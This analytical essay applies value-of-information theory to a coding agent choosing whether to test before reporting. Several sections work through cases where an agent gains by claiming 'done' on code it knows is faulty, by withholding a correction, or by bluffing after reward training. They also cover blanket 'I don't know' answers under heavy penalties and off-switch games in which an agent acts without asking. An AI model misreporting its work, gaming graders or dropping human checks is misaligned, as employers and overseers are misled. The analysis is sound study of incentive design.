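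Since everyone is alike, nobody trades, and each person's expected utility is 9.54. Suppose one person can secretly learn which state will occur. If it is state *a*, his 80 claims on state *b* are worthless, but he can still sell them for 40 units of present corn and buy 133 more claims on state *a*. If it is state *b*, he can sell his 200 claims on state *a* for 60 units and buy 120 more claims on state *b*. Before he looks, the prospect of these trades raises his expected utility to 10.21, an increase consistent with Good's theorem.

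If everyone learns the state at once, nobody will buy a worthless claim. Prices adjust until people are content to keep what they have, and expected utility stays at 9.54. One person could benefit from the information only because he could trade at prices set by people who didn't have it.

So far, public news has been useless but harmless. It does harm when people start with unequal holdings and dislike risk, because they want to insure one another by trading, and they can't do so once the state is known. Hirshleifer says, without giving numbers, that such a community would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the state before trading begins.

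In Rasmusen's example, Smith and Jones work for the same employer, who will fire one of them at random and promote the other. The fired man will end up with 0 and the promoted man with 100. They can agree beforehand that whoever is promoted will pay the other 50. Rasmusen assumes only that both dislike risk. If utility is the square root of wealth, Smith's prospects are as follows.

| Before the agreement | Smith's expected utility |
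|---|---|
| Neither has looked | 7.07 |
| Smith has looked, and Jones doesn't suspect it | 8.54 |
| Both have heard the news | 5 |

If both hear the news before signing, the worker with the promotion won't sign, so beforehand each faces an even chance of a utility of 0 or 10. That gives an expected utility of 5, the same as a certain 25, so each would give up as much as 25 of his guaranteed 50 to keep the news from coming out. If Smith looks secretly, he signs only when he is going to lose his job, and otherwise keeps the full 100. If Jones suspected this, he would refuse, because Smith's willingness to sign would mean that Jones would be the one paying.

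The news can hurt Smith and Jones only if it arrives before they sign. Hirshleifer makes the same point about markets, and thinks it more realistic to assume that people have already traded to the positions they want before the news arrives, in which case they have no reason to pay to keep it from coming out.

Public news can also do good if people still have time to change what they produce. In another version of Hirshleifer's model, each person can give up 1 unit of present corn to add 2.5 units to next year's harvest in one of the two states, but must choose the state in advance. News of the state lets everyone choose correctly, and this gain may outweigh the lost insurance. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002), in *The Value of Public Information in a Cournot Duopoly*, derive conditions under which public information helps or hurts two competing producers.

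### Predictors who have already reacted

In three of the four cases that Schwarz raises against the theorem, the other party acts before the chooser looks. One is Newcomb's problem with a free look inside the opaque box, which counts against the theorem only in evidential decision theory. Another is the case of the window and the two boxes, which he calls "Rain". Looking at the weather makes the chooser switch from the white box, worth $1, to the black one, worth 50 cents, even though the weather has nothing to do with the money.

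Schwarz says the case violates the condition that the answer to the question doesn't depend causally on the decision to look. That can't be right, because looking out of a window doesn't cause rain. His explanation of the crime novel works better here, because the chooser, like the novel's reader, learns more than the answer. If she learned only whether it was raining, she would still take the white box, and looking would be worth $1, the same as not looking. But she also learns that she has looked, which makes her switch, and by her original probabilities the switch costs her 50 cents.

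The third, "Middle Knowledge", is the case of the psychologist and the note. Before the chooser picks, each box seems to be worth 50 cents, because she can't tell which one the psychologist favoured. But choosing without the note is worth $1, since the psychologist has put the dollar in whichever box she would pick unaided. In Good's proof, the value of choosing now is the value of the best single act, here only 50 cents. Following the note is worth 90 cents, which is more than 50 cents but less than $1.

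According to Schwarz, this is the assumption that "Middle Knowledge" breaks. The note is dangerous to the chooser only if she hasn't made up her mind. If she settled on a box before reading the note, she would know where the dollar was and could ignore a note that said otherwise.

### Looking that nobody notices

If Carl finds out the state and Rita has no idea that he has, she still picks down. He gets 3 instead of 2.

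This also requires that Rita not expect Carl to look. Suppose Carl can privately learn the state for free, and Rita knows that he can. She can infer that he will, because he gains by looking whichever row she picks. So she picks Up, and Carl gets 0.3 if he looks and 0.2 if he doesn't. Refusing to look helps him only if she can see him refuse, and here he has no way to convince her that he hasn't looked.

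Such examples usually compare the equilibrium of one game with that of another. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the comparison should take place inside a single larger game that contains both. He then shows that a player whose information improves, while everyone else's stays the same, can't be worse off in equilibrium.

Carl's case illustrates this. Let q be Rita's probability that he has looked. Her expected payoff is 2(1 − q) from down and 1 from up, so she picks down when q is below 1/2 and up when it is above. The table gives Carl's payoffs.

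| | Carl hasn't looked | Carl has looked |
|---|---|---|
| q below 1/2, so Rita picks down | 2 | 3 |
| q above 1/2, so Rita picks up | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Carl does better if he has looked, whatever Rita believes. Looking hurts him only if it changes her belief, and a secret look doesn't. Neyman's result therefore shows that knowledge itself never hurts Carl. It doesn't imply that he should accept an offer of information that Rita will hear about, since accepting would also raise q.

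Comparing games is even harder when a game has several equilibria. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) points out that these equilibria can have different payoffs, and that adding noise to what a player sees can change the number of equilibria. There may then be no single payoff to compare before and after a player's information changes.

### Players who share one payoff

Even a look that everyone knows about doesn't lower the expected payoff if all the players share one payoff and carry out the best joint plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) use a theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to prove this for a version of the off-switch game in which the person and the machine each know things the other doesn't. The reasoning is similar to that behind Good's theorem. Better-informed players can still carry out any earlier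 plan by acting as if they knew less, and because they share a payoff, neither has a motive to abandon the best plan.

In one example, a machine has code for deleting files, and only the machine knows which of two types the code is. The person's operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and running code on an incompatible version does damage. If the person knows only the first digit of her version, the best joint plan has an expected payoff of 1, and the machine asks her permission before running either type of code. If she knows the full version number, the best plan has an expected payoff of 4/3, but the machine runs one type without asking. More information can't lower the expected payoff of their best joint plan, but it can reduce how often the person gets to decide.

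Players who always get the same payoff may still fail to find the best plan. In a game that Rasmusen calls Ranked Coordination, two players each choose "large" or "small". They get 2 each if both choose large, 1 each if both choose small, and −1 each if they differ. Both choosing large and both choosing small are equilibria, so news that led them to switch from large to small would lower both their payoffs from 2 to 1.

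Garber and colleagues also prove that giving the person more information can lower the payoff if she ignores what the machine's request reveals. For example, suppose an agent wants to install an update on one of three servers. Only the developer knows which server it is, and only the agent knows whether the update is in the old or the new format. All six combinations are equally likely, and not installing has a payoff of 0.

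| | Old format | New format |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | −5 | 3 |
| Server 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Server 3 | 0 | −5 |

Suppose the developer can tell only whether the server is number 3. She approves on servers 1 and 2, where the average payoff is 0.5, and refuses on server 3. The agent does best by cancelling old-format updates and asking her about new ones, which gives an expected payoff of 7/6. If she learns the exact server, she will also refuse on server 1, where the average is −1, because she overlooks that the agent asks only about new-format updates, which work there. The pair's best expected payoff then falls to 4/6.

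More information can benefit every player even when they don't share a payoff. *Positive value of information in games* shows that this happens whenever, with that information, one combination of payoffs is best for all the players. Rita and Carl's game doesn't meet this condition because, in state 1, Rita's best outcome pays each of them 2, while Carl's pays him 3 and her nothing.

### A check that the grader can see

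The coding agent's reliable test raised its expected payoff from 4 to 8, assuming the grader would treat a "done" report the same whether or not the agent had run the test. Suppose instead that the grader reads the log, takes a test run as a sign that the agent doubted its work, and deducts 6 points from any correct "done" that followed one. Testing first is now worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is less than the 4 expected from reporting without testing, so the agent should skip the test. With a deduction of d points, testing is worth 0.8 × (10 − d), which is below 4 whenever d is more than 5.

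If the grader can't see whether the agent ran the test, its treatment of the report can't depend on that, so testing can't hurt the agent in this way. This holds even if the grader assumes that every agent has tested and deducts 6 points from every correct "done". An untested "done" then has an expected score of −0.8, so an agent that doesn't test should report "not confirmed" and get 0. An agent that tests first still has an expected score of 3.2. Like Carl when Rita picks up, the agent is worse off than it would be with a more trusting grader, but skipping the test wouldn't help.

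Coding agents' checks are seldom secret, because the log records the commands they run. A grader's reaction to a check can also favour the agent. If the grader reviews tested reports more leniently, the test is worth more than 4. If the agent reports "not confirmed" whenever the reliable test fails, a heavier penalty for knowingly false claims doesn't reduce the test's value.

The agent has more reason to worry when the grader's aims differ from its own. If both want only a working program, Garber and colleagues' result applies, and a grader who sees the test has no reason to punish it. But a grader who misread every test run as a sign of doubt might still reject good work, much as the developer refuses a safe update on server 1. A grader who wants agents to test can remove this risk by announcing in advance that the score won't depend on whether they test, as long as the agents believe it.

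## Whether the check is free

Even a grader who doesn't mind whether an agent ran a test may penalize it for the time the test took. Good's theorem then no longer implies that the agent should test, because it assumes that gathering evidence is free. The *net value* of a test is the value of the information minus the cost of getting it. An agent that maximizes expected utility should run the test if its net value is positive and skip it if its net value is negative.

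### What a test is worth paying for

The perfect test raises the agent's expected payoff from 4 to 8, so the agent should run it at any cost below 4. At a cost of 3, the agent ends up with 7 after a pass and −3 after a failure, for an expected payoff of 5, which is better than the 4 from reporting without the test. At a cost of 5, the expected payoff from testing is 3, so the agent should report at once.

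Now suppose the only test available catches half of all faults and never fails a correct program. It passes all the correct programs (0.8) and half of the faulty ones (0.1), and it fails the other faulty ones (0.1). After a pass, the agent is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, sure that its program is right, and reports "done". After a failure, it reports "not confirmed". Its expected payoff is

0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 0 = 6,

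so this test is worth 6 − 4 = 2.

These tests help only by stopping a false "done", which would lose 20. If the agent would otherwise report "done", a test with no false alarms is worth 20 times the probability of a fault times the share of faults it catches. This value falls linearly as the agent grows more confident that there is no fault.

| Probability that the program is right | Value of the perfect test | Value of the test that catches half of faults |
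|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

If either test costs 1, an agent that is more than 0.95 sure should skip both. An overconfident agent can therefore skip tests that are worth running. Suppose an agent thinks its programs are 0.95 likely to be right when only 0.8 of them are. It will value a perfect test at 1 and turn it down if it costs 2. Over many reports it will average 4, when it could have averaged 6 by testing.

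Information can have a cost even when there is no fee. In a pricing problem that Chade and Schlee (2001) describe in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, a firm learns about demand by charging a price other than the one that looks most profitable today. The cost of the information is the profit the firm gives up.

### When to stop checking

An agent that can run several tests has to decide after each one whether to run another. Suppose each test lowers the agent's payoff by 1, never fails a correct program, and catches half of the faults that earlier tests missed. If a test fails, the program is faulty and the agent reports "not confirmed". After each pass the agent is more confident that the program is correct, so the next test is worth less.

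| Tests passed so far | Probability that the program is right | Value of one more test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.59 |

The agent should run one test, run another if the program passes, and report "done" after two passes. Under this plan, being right adds 8 to the expected payoff (0.8 × 10), and faults that pass both tests subtract 1 (0.05 × 20). The tests subtract another 1.9 on average, because the program fails the first test one time in ten and the agent doesn't need a second. The expected payoff is therefore 5.1, compared with 5 for running a single test or for committing to two in advance.

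The chance to buy a second test raises the value of the first from 2 to 2.1. *The Value of Sequential Information* gives the general reason: an early observation helps the buyer make the original decision and also decide whether to pay for more observations.

In this example the agent can decide on each test by asking whether it is worth its cost. That approach can mislead when the steps depend on one another. Suppose the agent must build a test environment, at a cost of 1.5, before it can run a perfect test that costs 1. The agent learns nothing about the program by building the environment, so that step has a net value of −1.5 by itself. But the two steps together cost 2.5 and are worth 4. Pettigrew compares such cases to a course of dental work, which can be worth starting even though some of the appointments will make things worse. The patient has to be fairly confident of finishing,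 though. If the agent thinks the environment will work with probability f, starting has a net value of 3f − 1.5, so it should start only if f is above one half.

Once the agent has built the environment, the 1.5 is gone whatever it does next. If the test turns out to cost 3.5 instead of 1, the agent should still run it, because the test is worth 4, even though the two steps together will have cost 5. If the test turns out to cost 4.5, the agent should skip it. On Pettigrew's account, an inquirer also stops when the stakes fall or a cheaper method appears. In his example, a detective stops searching a day of security footage after learning that DNA testing is cheap.

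By the same reasoning, it can be rational to check something twice. Someone who pulls a locked door, walks away and comes back to pull it again learns very little, because a door that held the first time will almost certainly hold again. Pettigrew thinks the second pull can still be worthwhile if the stakes are high and the walk is short. A coding agent that reruns an identical test on an unchanged program also usually learns very little, and if the test always gives the same result, the rerun is worth nothing.

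In another of Pettigrew's cases, a traveller packed a hot sauce three days ago and was 99% sure he had. Now he has only a memory of packing it, and he may be just 90% sure. An agent that tested its program early in a long session and no longer has the output could be in the same position. By the table above, a perfect test is worth 0.2 at 99% confidence and 2 at 90%. If running the test lowers the payoff by 1, the agent would have been wrong to retest at first and is right to retest now.

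### Why a little information may not be worth its price

Suppose instead that the agent can choose the accuracy of the test it buys. The test gives the correct verdict with the same probability whether the program is right or faulty. An accuracy of 50% is no better than a coin flip, and each percentage point above that costs 0.06.

| Accuracy | Probability that the program is right after a failure | Value | Cost | Net value |
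|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.73 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.57 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

At any accuracy below two thirds, the agent would report "done" even after a failure, so the test is worthless. Above two thirds, each extra percentage point of accuracy is worth 0.12, twice its price. The agent should therefore buy the perfect test, but an agent that could buy at most 75% accuracy should buy nothing. If the price rose above 0.08 a point, the fifty points needed for a perfect test would cost more than the 4 it is worth, and the agent should buy none.

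The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that, under certain conditions, the first small amount of information has zero marginal value. Chade and Schlee explain that people therefore won't buy information in small quantities, and that demand for it can jump as the price changes.

The theorem also holds when the agent has more than two reports to choose from. Suppose the agent must state a probability that its program is right, and loses 100 times the squared distance between its answer and the truth (1 if the program is right, 0 if it is faulty). If it starts at 0.5, a test with an accuracy of 51% is worth 0.01, one with 60% is worth 1, and a perfect one is worth 25. The 60% test improves on a coin flip by ten times as much as the 51% test, but is worth a hundred times as much. This is because a slightly informative test changes the agent's answer only slightly, and a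 slight change from what was the best answer before the test gains almost nothing.

Radner and Stiglitz's conditions can fail. If the agent starts at exactly 2/3, where the two reports tie, even the weakest evidence makes it prefer one of them. A test with an accuracy of 51% is then worth about 0.13, more than twice its price. The conditions also fail for a test that rarely finds anything but is decisive when it does. Chade and Schlee give an abstract example. In the report example, for an agent that starts at 0.8, a test with no false alarms is worth 0.04 if it catches one fault in a hundred and 0.08 if it catches two, so there is no initial range in which the test is worthless.

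This suggests that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information, as Radner and Stiglitz themselves said. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far the evidence is expected to move the agent's probabilities. If the agent always gets the most useful evidence of a given amount, the first increment has positive value and later increments are never worth more than earlier ones. If it always gets the least useful evidence, the first increment has no value for almost any starting probabilities.

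An agent with a small budget should therefore choose evidence that has a small chance of being decisive, such as a quick test for the likeliest fault, over vague evidence about the whole program. But Whitmeyer's favourable result assumes that the agent can choose any evidence up to a given amount, whereas a coding agent usually has to choose among existing tests. Chade and Schlee admit that their conditions for the first stretch of information to be worthless are strong, but they conclude that, in a general model, it is hard to rule out some range over which each further increment of information is worth more than the last.

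### The cost of thinking

After running a test, the agent still has to read and interpret the output. Neth counts processing and storing information as costs, along with thinking too long before acting. Good's proof leaves these out by assuming that the agent instantly updates its probabilities and finds the best act.

In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model an agent that chooses an algorithm and receives a payoff that depends on its answer, with a penalty for computing time. In their main example, the agent is asked whether a given number is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and "pass" earns $1. The number itself settles the question, so the agent has nothing to observe, but if the number is long, the agent may do better to pass than to compute the answer.

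In a smaller version, a correct answer earns 10, "pass" earns 1, and running an algorithm for more than about a million steps subtracts 10. A correct but late answer is worth 0, less than passing at once. An agent that is sure its algorithm is accurate but unsure how long it will take should run it only if the chance of finishing in time is above one in ten.

If an agent incurs a penalty for each piece of evidence it processes, ignoring evidence after a certain point also becomes rational. Halpern and colleagues describe an agent that receives a series of signals about a fact and incurs a small penalty for each one it processes. Eventually it is confident enough that another signal isn't worth reading, and it ignores the rest. Early evidence therefore has more influence than late evidence, a bias that psychologists have found in people.

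Two agents offered the same evidence can reach opposite conclusions. Suppose each signal multiplies or divides the odds on a claim by three, and an agent stops reading once it is 0.9 sure either way. The signals are one in favour followed by three against. An agent that starts at 0.75 reaches 0.9 after the first signal and stops, believing the claim. An agent that starts at 0.5 reads all four and ends up 0.9 sure that the claim is false. If the first agent had read everything, it would have been only 0.25 sure of the claim. A coding agent that reads a long log from the top could make the same mistake if the passing tests come before the failures.

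Because computation takes time, information can also have value when Good's formula assigns it none. Halpern and colleagues imagine a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth $1,000,000 to the agent. The safe has a 40-digit binary combination. Learning the first 20 digits of the combination doesn't change the agent's probabilities for the secret number, but at one attempt per second, it cuts the time needed to try every combination from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

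The coding agent can benefit in the same way. Suppose writing a perfect test would use 5 units of payoff, so that the agent should skip it. A note on how to use an existing test framework would cut this to 2.5. The note gives no evidence about whether the program is correct, but it raises the test's net value to 1.5, so the agent should give up as much as 1.5 units to get the note.

Working out what a test is worth also takes computation, and so does deciding whether to do that calculation. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of accounting for computation to Good and the economist Herbert Simon. Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility while allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. This doesn't end the regress, because the agent still has to decide how much to think, and at some point it has to rely on a rule it doesn't evaluate.

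In the report example, an agent can sometimes reject a test without working out how reliable it is. No test can be worth more than a perfect one, and for an agent inclined to report "done", a perfect test is worth 20 times the probability of a fault. An agent that is 0.99 sure there is no fault can therefore reject any test that takes more than 0.2 units of payoff to run. This rule requires only one multiplication, but it depends on how accurately the agent estimates its own chance of error.

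### Who sets the cost

A test uses computing time and may delay the work, and the agent's employer bears both losses. The agent loses whatever the grader deducts from its score, which may differ from the employer's loss.

Suppose running the perfect test really costs 1, but the grader deducts 5 for the extra time or tokens (the units of text a language model processes, by which providers usually charge). The agent expects 8 − 5 = 3 if it tests and 4 if it doesn't, so it skips the test. Suppose also that the employer gains 10 from a correct "done", loses 20 from a false one, and gets nothing from "not confirmed". The employer expects 8 − 1 = 7 with the test and 4 without it. Skipping the test therefore gains the agent 1 and loses the employer 3. Over a hundred reports, the employer saves 100 on tests and loses 400 to twenty false reports. If the test were really free, the employer would lose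 4 per report, the test's full value.

A grader that deducts too little causes the opposite problem. If the test really costs 6 and the grader deducts nothing, the agent will run it every time, and the employer's expected payoff will be 2 instead of 4.

A grader could try to prevent both problems by deducting exactly what the test costs, but this works only if the rest of the score also matches what the employer cares about. Suppose the test costs 5 and the grader deducts 5, but a false "done" costs the employer 100 and the grader deducts only 20 for it. The agent skips the test, because it is worth only 0.2 × 20 = 4 to the agent. The employer then expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 from the untested report, compared with 8 − 5 = 3 if the agent had tested.

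Time limits can also penalize checks, though less obviously. Suppose the grader deducts nothing for testing but gives 0 to any late report, and the agent thinks the perfect test has a chance r of making its report late. Testing then has an expected payoff of 8(1 − r), so the agent should skip it if r is above one half. The employer might have been happy to wait a few more minutes. Extending the deadline would remove the agent's reason to skip the test, provided the grader would find out about a false "done".

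## Whether the payoff follows the truth or the report

A grader can discourage checks even without penalizing them. Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the grader always detects a false "done". But a grader may read only the final message, or run a few tests that miss the fault, and then a false "done" gets the same payoff as a true one. A payoff that depends only on what the agent says is *report-based*. Most real graders detect some false reports but not all.

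### The value of a check when claims earn the reward

Let p be the probability that the program is right, so that a correct "done" earns 10 with probability p. Let D be the payoff for admitting a fault, and F the expected payoff for reporting "done" on a faulty program. An agent that reports "done" without testing expects

10p + (1 − p) × F.

An agent that runs the reliable test first also gets 10 whenever the program is right. When the program is faulty, the agent knows it, and can either admit the fault or report "done" anyway. It picks whichever pays more, so it expects

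10p + (1 − p) × (the larger of D and F).

The value of the test is the difference between the two:

(1 − p) × (the larger of 0 and D − F).

This holds as long as "done" is the best report for an agent that hasn't tested. The test changes the report only if the program is faulty and admitting the fault has a higher payoff than hiding it. In the original example, D is 0 and F is −20, which gives 0.2 × 20 = 4, as before.

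Let d be the *detection rate*, the probability that the grader discovers a false claim of success. A false "done" loses 20 if the grader discovers it and earns 10 otherwise, so F = 10 × (1 − d) − 20 × d = 10 − 30d. With D still at 0 and p at 0.8, the payoffs are as follows.

| Detection rate d | F | "Done" without testing | Test first | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
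| 0.2 | 4 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.75 | −12.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 2.5 |
| 1 | −20 | 4 | 8 | 4 |

If the detection rate d is below 1/3, the agent reports "done" even after watching its program fail the test. The same payoffs that made "done" worth reporting only above a confidence of 2/3 now require a probability above 2/3 that the grader will accept the claim. For a program the agent knows to be faulty, that probability is 1 − d, which is above 2/3 whenever d is below 1/3. The 1/3 threshold therefore doesn't depend on how likely the program was to work in the first place.

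A less reliable test is useful only with a more watchful grader. The flaky test fails one correct program in ten, so a program that fails it still has a 0.29 chance of being right, and reporting "done" is more tempting than after a failure on the reliable test. The flaky test is worth nothing until d passes about 0.47, and at d = 0.5 it is worth only 0.2.

### Worthless, but not harmful

None of the seven premises of Good's theorem requires payoffs to reward the truth. They do require that looking leave the payoffs unchanged, and a grader that is easy to fool can meet that requirement. An agent that has seen the test fail can still report "done" and receive the same payoff as if it hadn't looked. So the value of a free test can't fall below zero, however poor the grader. At d = 0, the payoff for "done" is 10 whether or not the program works, so no test result could make the agent prefer another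 report, and the test's value is exactly zero. Looking can lower the expected payoff only if one of the premises fails, for example because the agent must disclose any fault it finds.

At d = 0.2, the test is worth zero, so an agent should skip it if running it lowers the payoff by even 0.01. At d = 0.5, the agent should accept a loss of up to 1 to run the test, a quarter of what the test is worth when the grader catches everything.

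With its payoffs from the last section, the employer still expects 4 from an untested report and 8 from one that depends on the test result. If d is below one third, requiring the agent to run the test doesn't get the employer the extra 4 points, because the agent will report "done" even when the test fails.

A heavier penalty is one of three changes to the payoffs that could bring this about without better detection. If a discovered false "done" loses L points instead of 20, the threshold is 10/(10 + L), so a grader that catches one false claim in ten must deduct more than 90 points for each one it catches.

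The grader could also raise D, the reward for admitting a fault. At d = 0.2, F is 4, so the test has positive value once D is above 4, and at D = 6 it is worth 0.4. But "not confirmed" earns D on good programs too, so if D is above 8.8, the agent does best to report "not confirmed" on everything it hasn't tested. Raising D further then lowers the value of the test, which falls back to zero at D = 10, where "not confirmed" earns as much as success.

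The last is easy repair. A failed test often shows the agent where the fault is. If fixing it lowers the agent's payoff by 3 and a true "done" then earns 10, the agent's best alternative to a false claim is worth 7 instead of 0, so the test has value at any detection rate above one in ten. At d = 0.2, the test is worth 0.6. But if the grader catches no false claims, a repaired program earns no more than a broken one, so even a repair that takes no effort doesn't raise the agent's payoff.

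### Paying for a stated probability

A grader could ask the agent how likely its program is to be right, instead of asking for "done" or "not confirmed", and score the answer once the truth is known. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster can't expect a better score than it gets by stating what it believes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) credits the idea to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that forecasters couldn't exploit by being dishonest. It credits the first clear statement of the general condition to John McCarthy in 1956. Good had written about one such rule, the logarithmic score, in 1952.

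Brier's rule penalizes the squared distance between the stated probability and the truth. Suppose the agent loses 100 times that squared distance, as in the last section. If it believes the program is right with probability 0.8 and says so, it loses 4 when the program is right and 64 when it is faulty, for an expected loss of 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16. Bluffing no longer helps, because saying 0.9 would give an expected loss of 17, and saying 1 would give 20.

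With the reliable test, the agent can report 1 or 0 and lose nothing, so the test is worth 16. The flaky test is worth about 10.3. Even the weak test, which was worth nothing to an agent with only two reports to choose from, is worth 0.24.

An agent with belief p has an expected loss of 100 × p × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at either end. Waghmare and Ziegel show that every proper scoring rule has an expected-loss curve that, like this one, never bends upwards. It is the graph Skyrms used for Good's theorem turned upside down, with losses in place of payoffs. If the rule is *strictly* proper, so that only the honest answer is best, the curve has no straight stretches, and the agent expects a lower loss if it first gathers evidence that might change its probability. Similarly, *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) states that if two forecasters start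 from the same beliefs, the better-informed one has the higher expected score. According to *The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014), more information fails to help only when it leaves the forecast unchanged.

A proper scoring rule gives an agent an incentive to report honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will gather much evidence first. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that proper rules differ in how strongly they reward costly information gathering. In its example, an expert can flip a coin to learn about it before making a forecast, and the number of flips the expert makes depends on the rule.

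The squared score and the logarithmic score show the difference. Under the logarithmic score, the agent's loss is proportional to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose the grader scales both rules so that a perfect test is worth 25 to an agent whose probability is 0.5.

| Agent's belief that the program is right | Perfect test, squared score | Perfect test, logarithmic score |
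|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 18.0 |
| 0.99 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If the test costs 1.5, an agent that is 0.99 sure should run it under the logarithmic score and skip it under the squared one, though it would be equally honest under both. *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a LessWrong post, explains the logarithmic column. Under that score, evidence is worth a fixed amount per bit of information it carries about the outcome. Here that amount is 25, and the perfect test carries about 0.72 bits for an agent that is 0.8 sure.

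### Scoring the grader's verdict instead of the truth

A scoring rule relies on the grader to determine the truth. Suppose the grader uses the squared score but treats every program as right unless it finds a fault, and it finds a fault in a broken program with probability 0.2. If the agent believes a program is right with probability 0.8, its best answer is the probability that the grader will treat the program as right, which is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. If a test then fails, the agent knows that the program is broken, but its best answer is 0.8. The rule is still proper, but it rewards an accurate forecast of the grader's verdict.

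Under this rule, the reliable test is worth 16 × d², or 0.64 at a detection rate of d = 0.2, whereas it is worth zero with two reports. Its value falls quickly as detection gets worse, but reaches zero only at d = 0.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, make the same distinction. Scoring rules can measure the value of information if the truth eventually becomes known. Otherwise, a person has to judge what the information is worth, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's ratings of their answers. That person usually knows less than whoever supplies the information.

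In their example, a buyer is forecasting an event that she thinks has a probability of 0.1. An adviser knows a fact that would raise her forecast to 0.4, and also a second fact that, added to the first, would bring it down to 0.2. She pays for how much the advice seems to improve her forecast once she has heard it. By the logarithmic score (using natural logarithms), the improvement looks like 0.31 if the adviser tells her only the first fact and 0.04 if it tells her both. The adviser does better by leaving out the correction. (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare the gains she would make if the event happened, which are larger but come in the same order.)

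On the paper's numbers, such an adviser would look up the second fact if it didn't already know it. Given the first fact, the second is favourable two times in three, and telling the buyer both would then raise her forecast to 0.5, an apparent improvement of 0.51. If the second fact is unfavourable, the adviser can keep quiet about it. Looking therefore raises its expected reward from 0.31 to 0.44, provided the buyer doesn't take silence as a bad sign. So evidence can be useful to an agent whose reward depends on how its report sounds, because it helps the agent choose what to say, but the buyer may be no better off.

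Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose asking further copies of the same model for information that might change the buyer's mind, and calculating every copy's reward only after she has heard all of it. A copy can then earn a reward by supplying the correction that the first one left out. They acknowledge that this doesn't always work, because a model can expect a higher reward for leaving out a true claim that is easy to attack and very hard to defend.

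### Training a model to bluff

Payoffs can shape an agent's reports without the agent calculating any of this. Developers train language models by rewarding some answers over others, which makes the rewarded answers more common. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study when this kind of training teaches a model to make claims that nobody can check.

In one task, a model reads a Python function and says whether it is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Tests cannot prove that a function is correct, so the model receives a reward of b for answering "correct", without any check. It receives r for a counterexample that the checker accepts and nothing for one that fails.

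When the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r with probability p, where p now stands for the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts. Honesty earns pr on average, so it should win when pr/b > 1. In the formula for the value of a check, b is F, the payoff for claiming success on faulty work, and pr is D.

GRPO, the training method, samples eight answers to each question and raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average. When a group contains both bluffs and honest attempts, the update should favour whichever kind has the higher average reward. The prediction is that models trained above pr/b = 1 stay honest and models trained below it learn to bluff.

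Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions. Four used logic puzzles in which a model has to say whether a goal follows from some facts and rules. The model receives a reward of b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, and r for answering "underivable" with a complete list of what does follow. These four conditions covered proofs two and three steps deep, each with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and with the same model after extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. Two more used the Python task, one with a Qwen coding model and one with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

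The last condition used grade-school maths problems and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A right answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty, much like the scheme that Kalai and colleagues propose. Because "I don't know" has a guaranteed payoff, the risk is that the model gives up on problems it could solve. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the predicted threshold is a penalty of 2.34.

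A run "survives" if the model still gives the honest verdict on at least 60% of the cases where it could bluff, and "collapses" if it does so on at most 20%. In the maths task, the measure is the share of problems the model answers.

| Condition | p before training | Every run collapsed at pr/b = | Every run survived at pr/b = |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, two steps | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Logic, two steps, extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
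| Logic, three steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Logic, three steps, extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Python, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Python, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

The last two columns give the nearest ratios on either side of the threshold. No run above pr/b = 1 ended in collapse. Below it, collapse could be fast. Before training, the Qwen coder recognized 66% of buggy programs. When a bluff earned 0.3 and a confirmed counterexample earned 0.388, an honest attempt was worth about 0.285 on average, slightly less than the bluff, and after 20 training steps the model called every buggy program correct. When a counterexample earned 0.817 instead, the model still recognized 74% of buggy programs after 100 steps.

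In the maths task, a penalty four times the predicted threshold made the model answer "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

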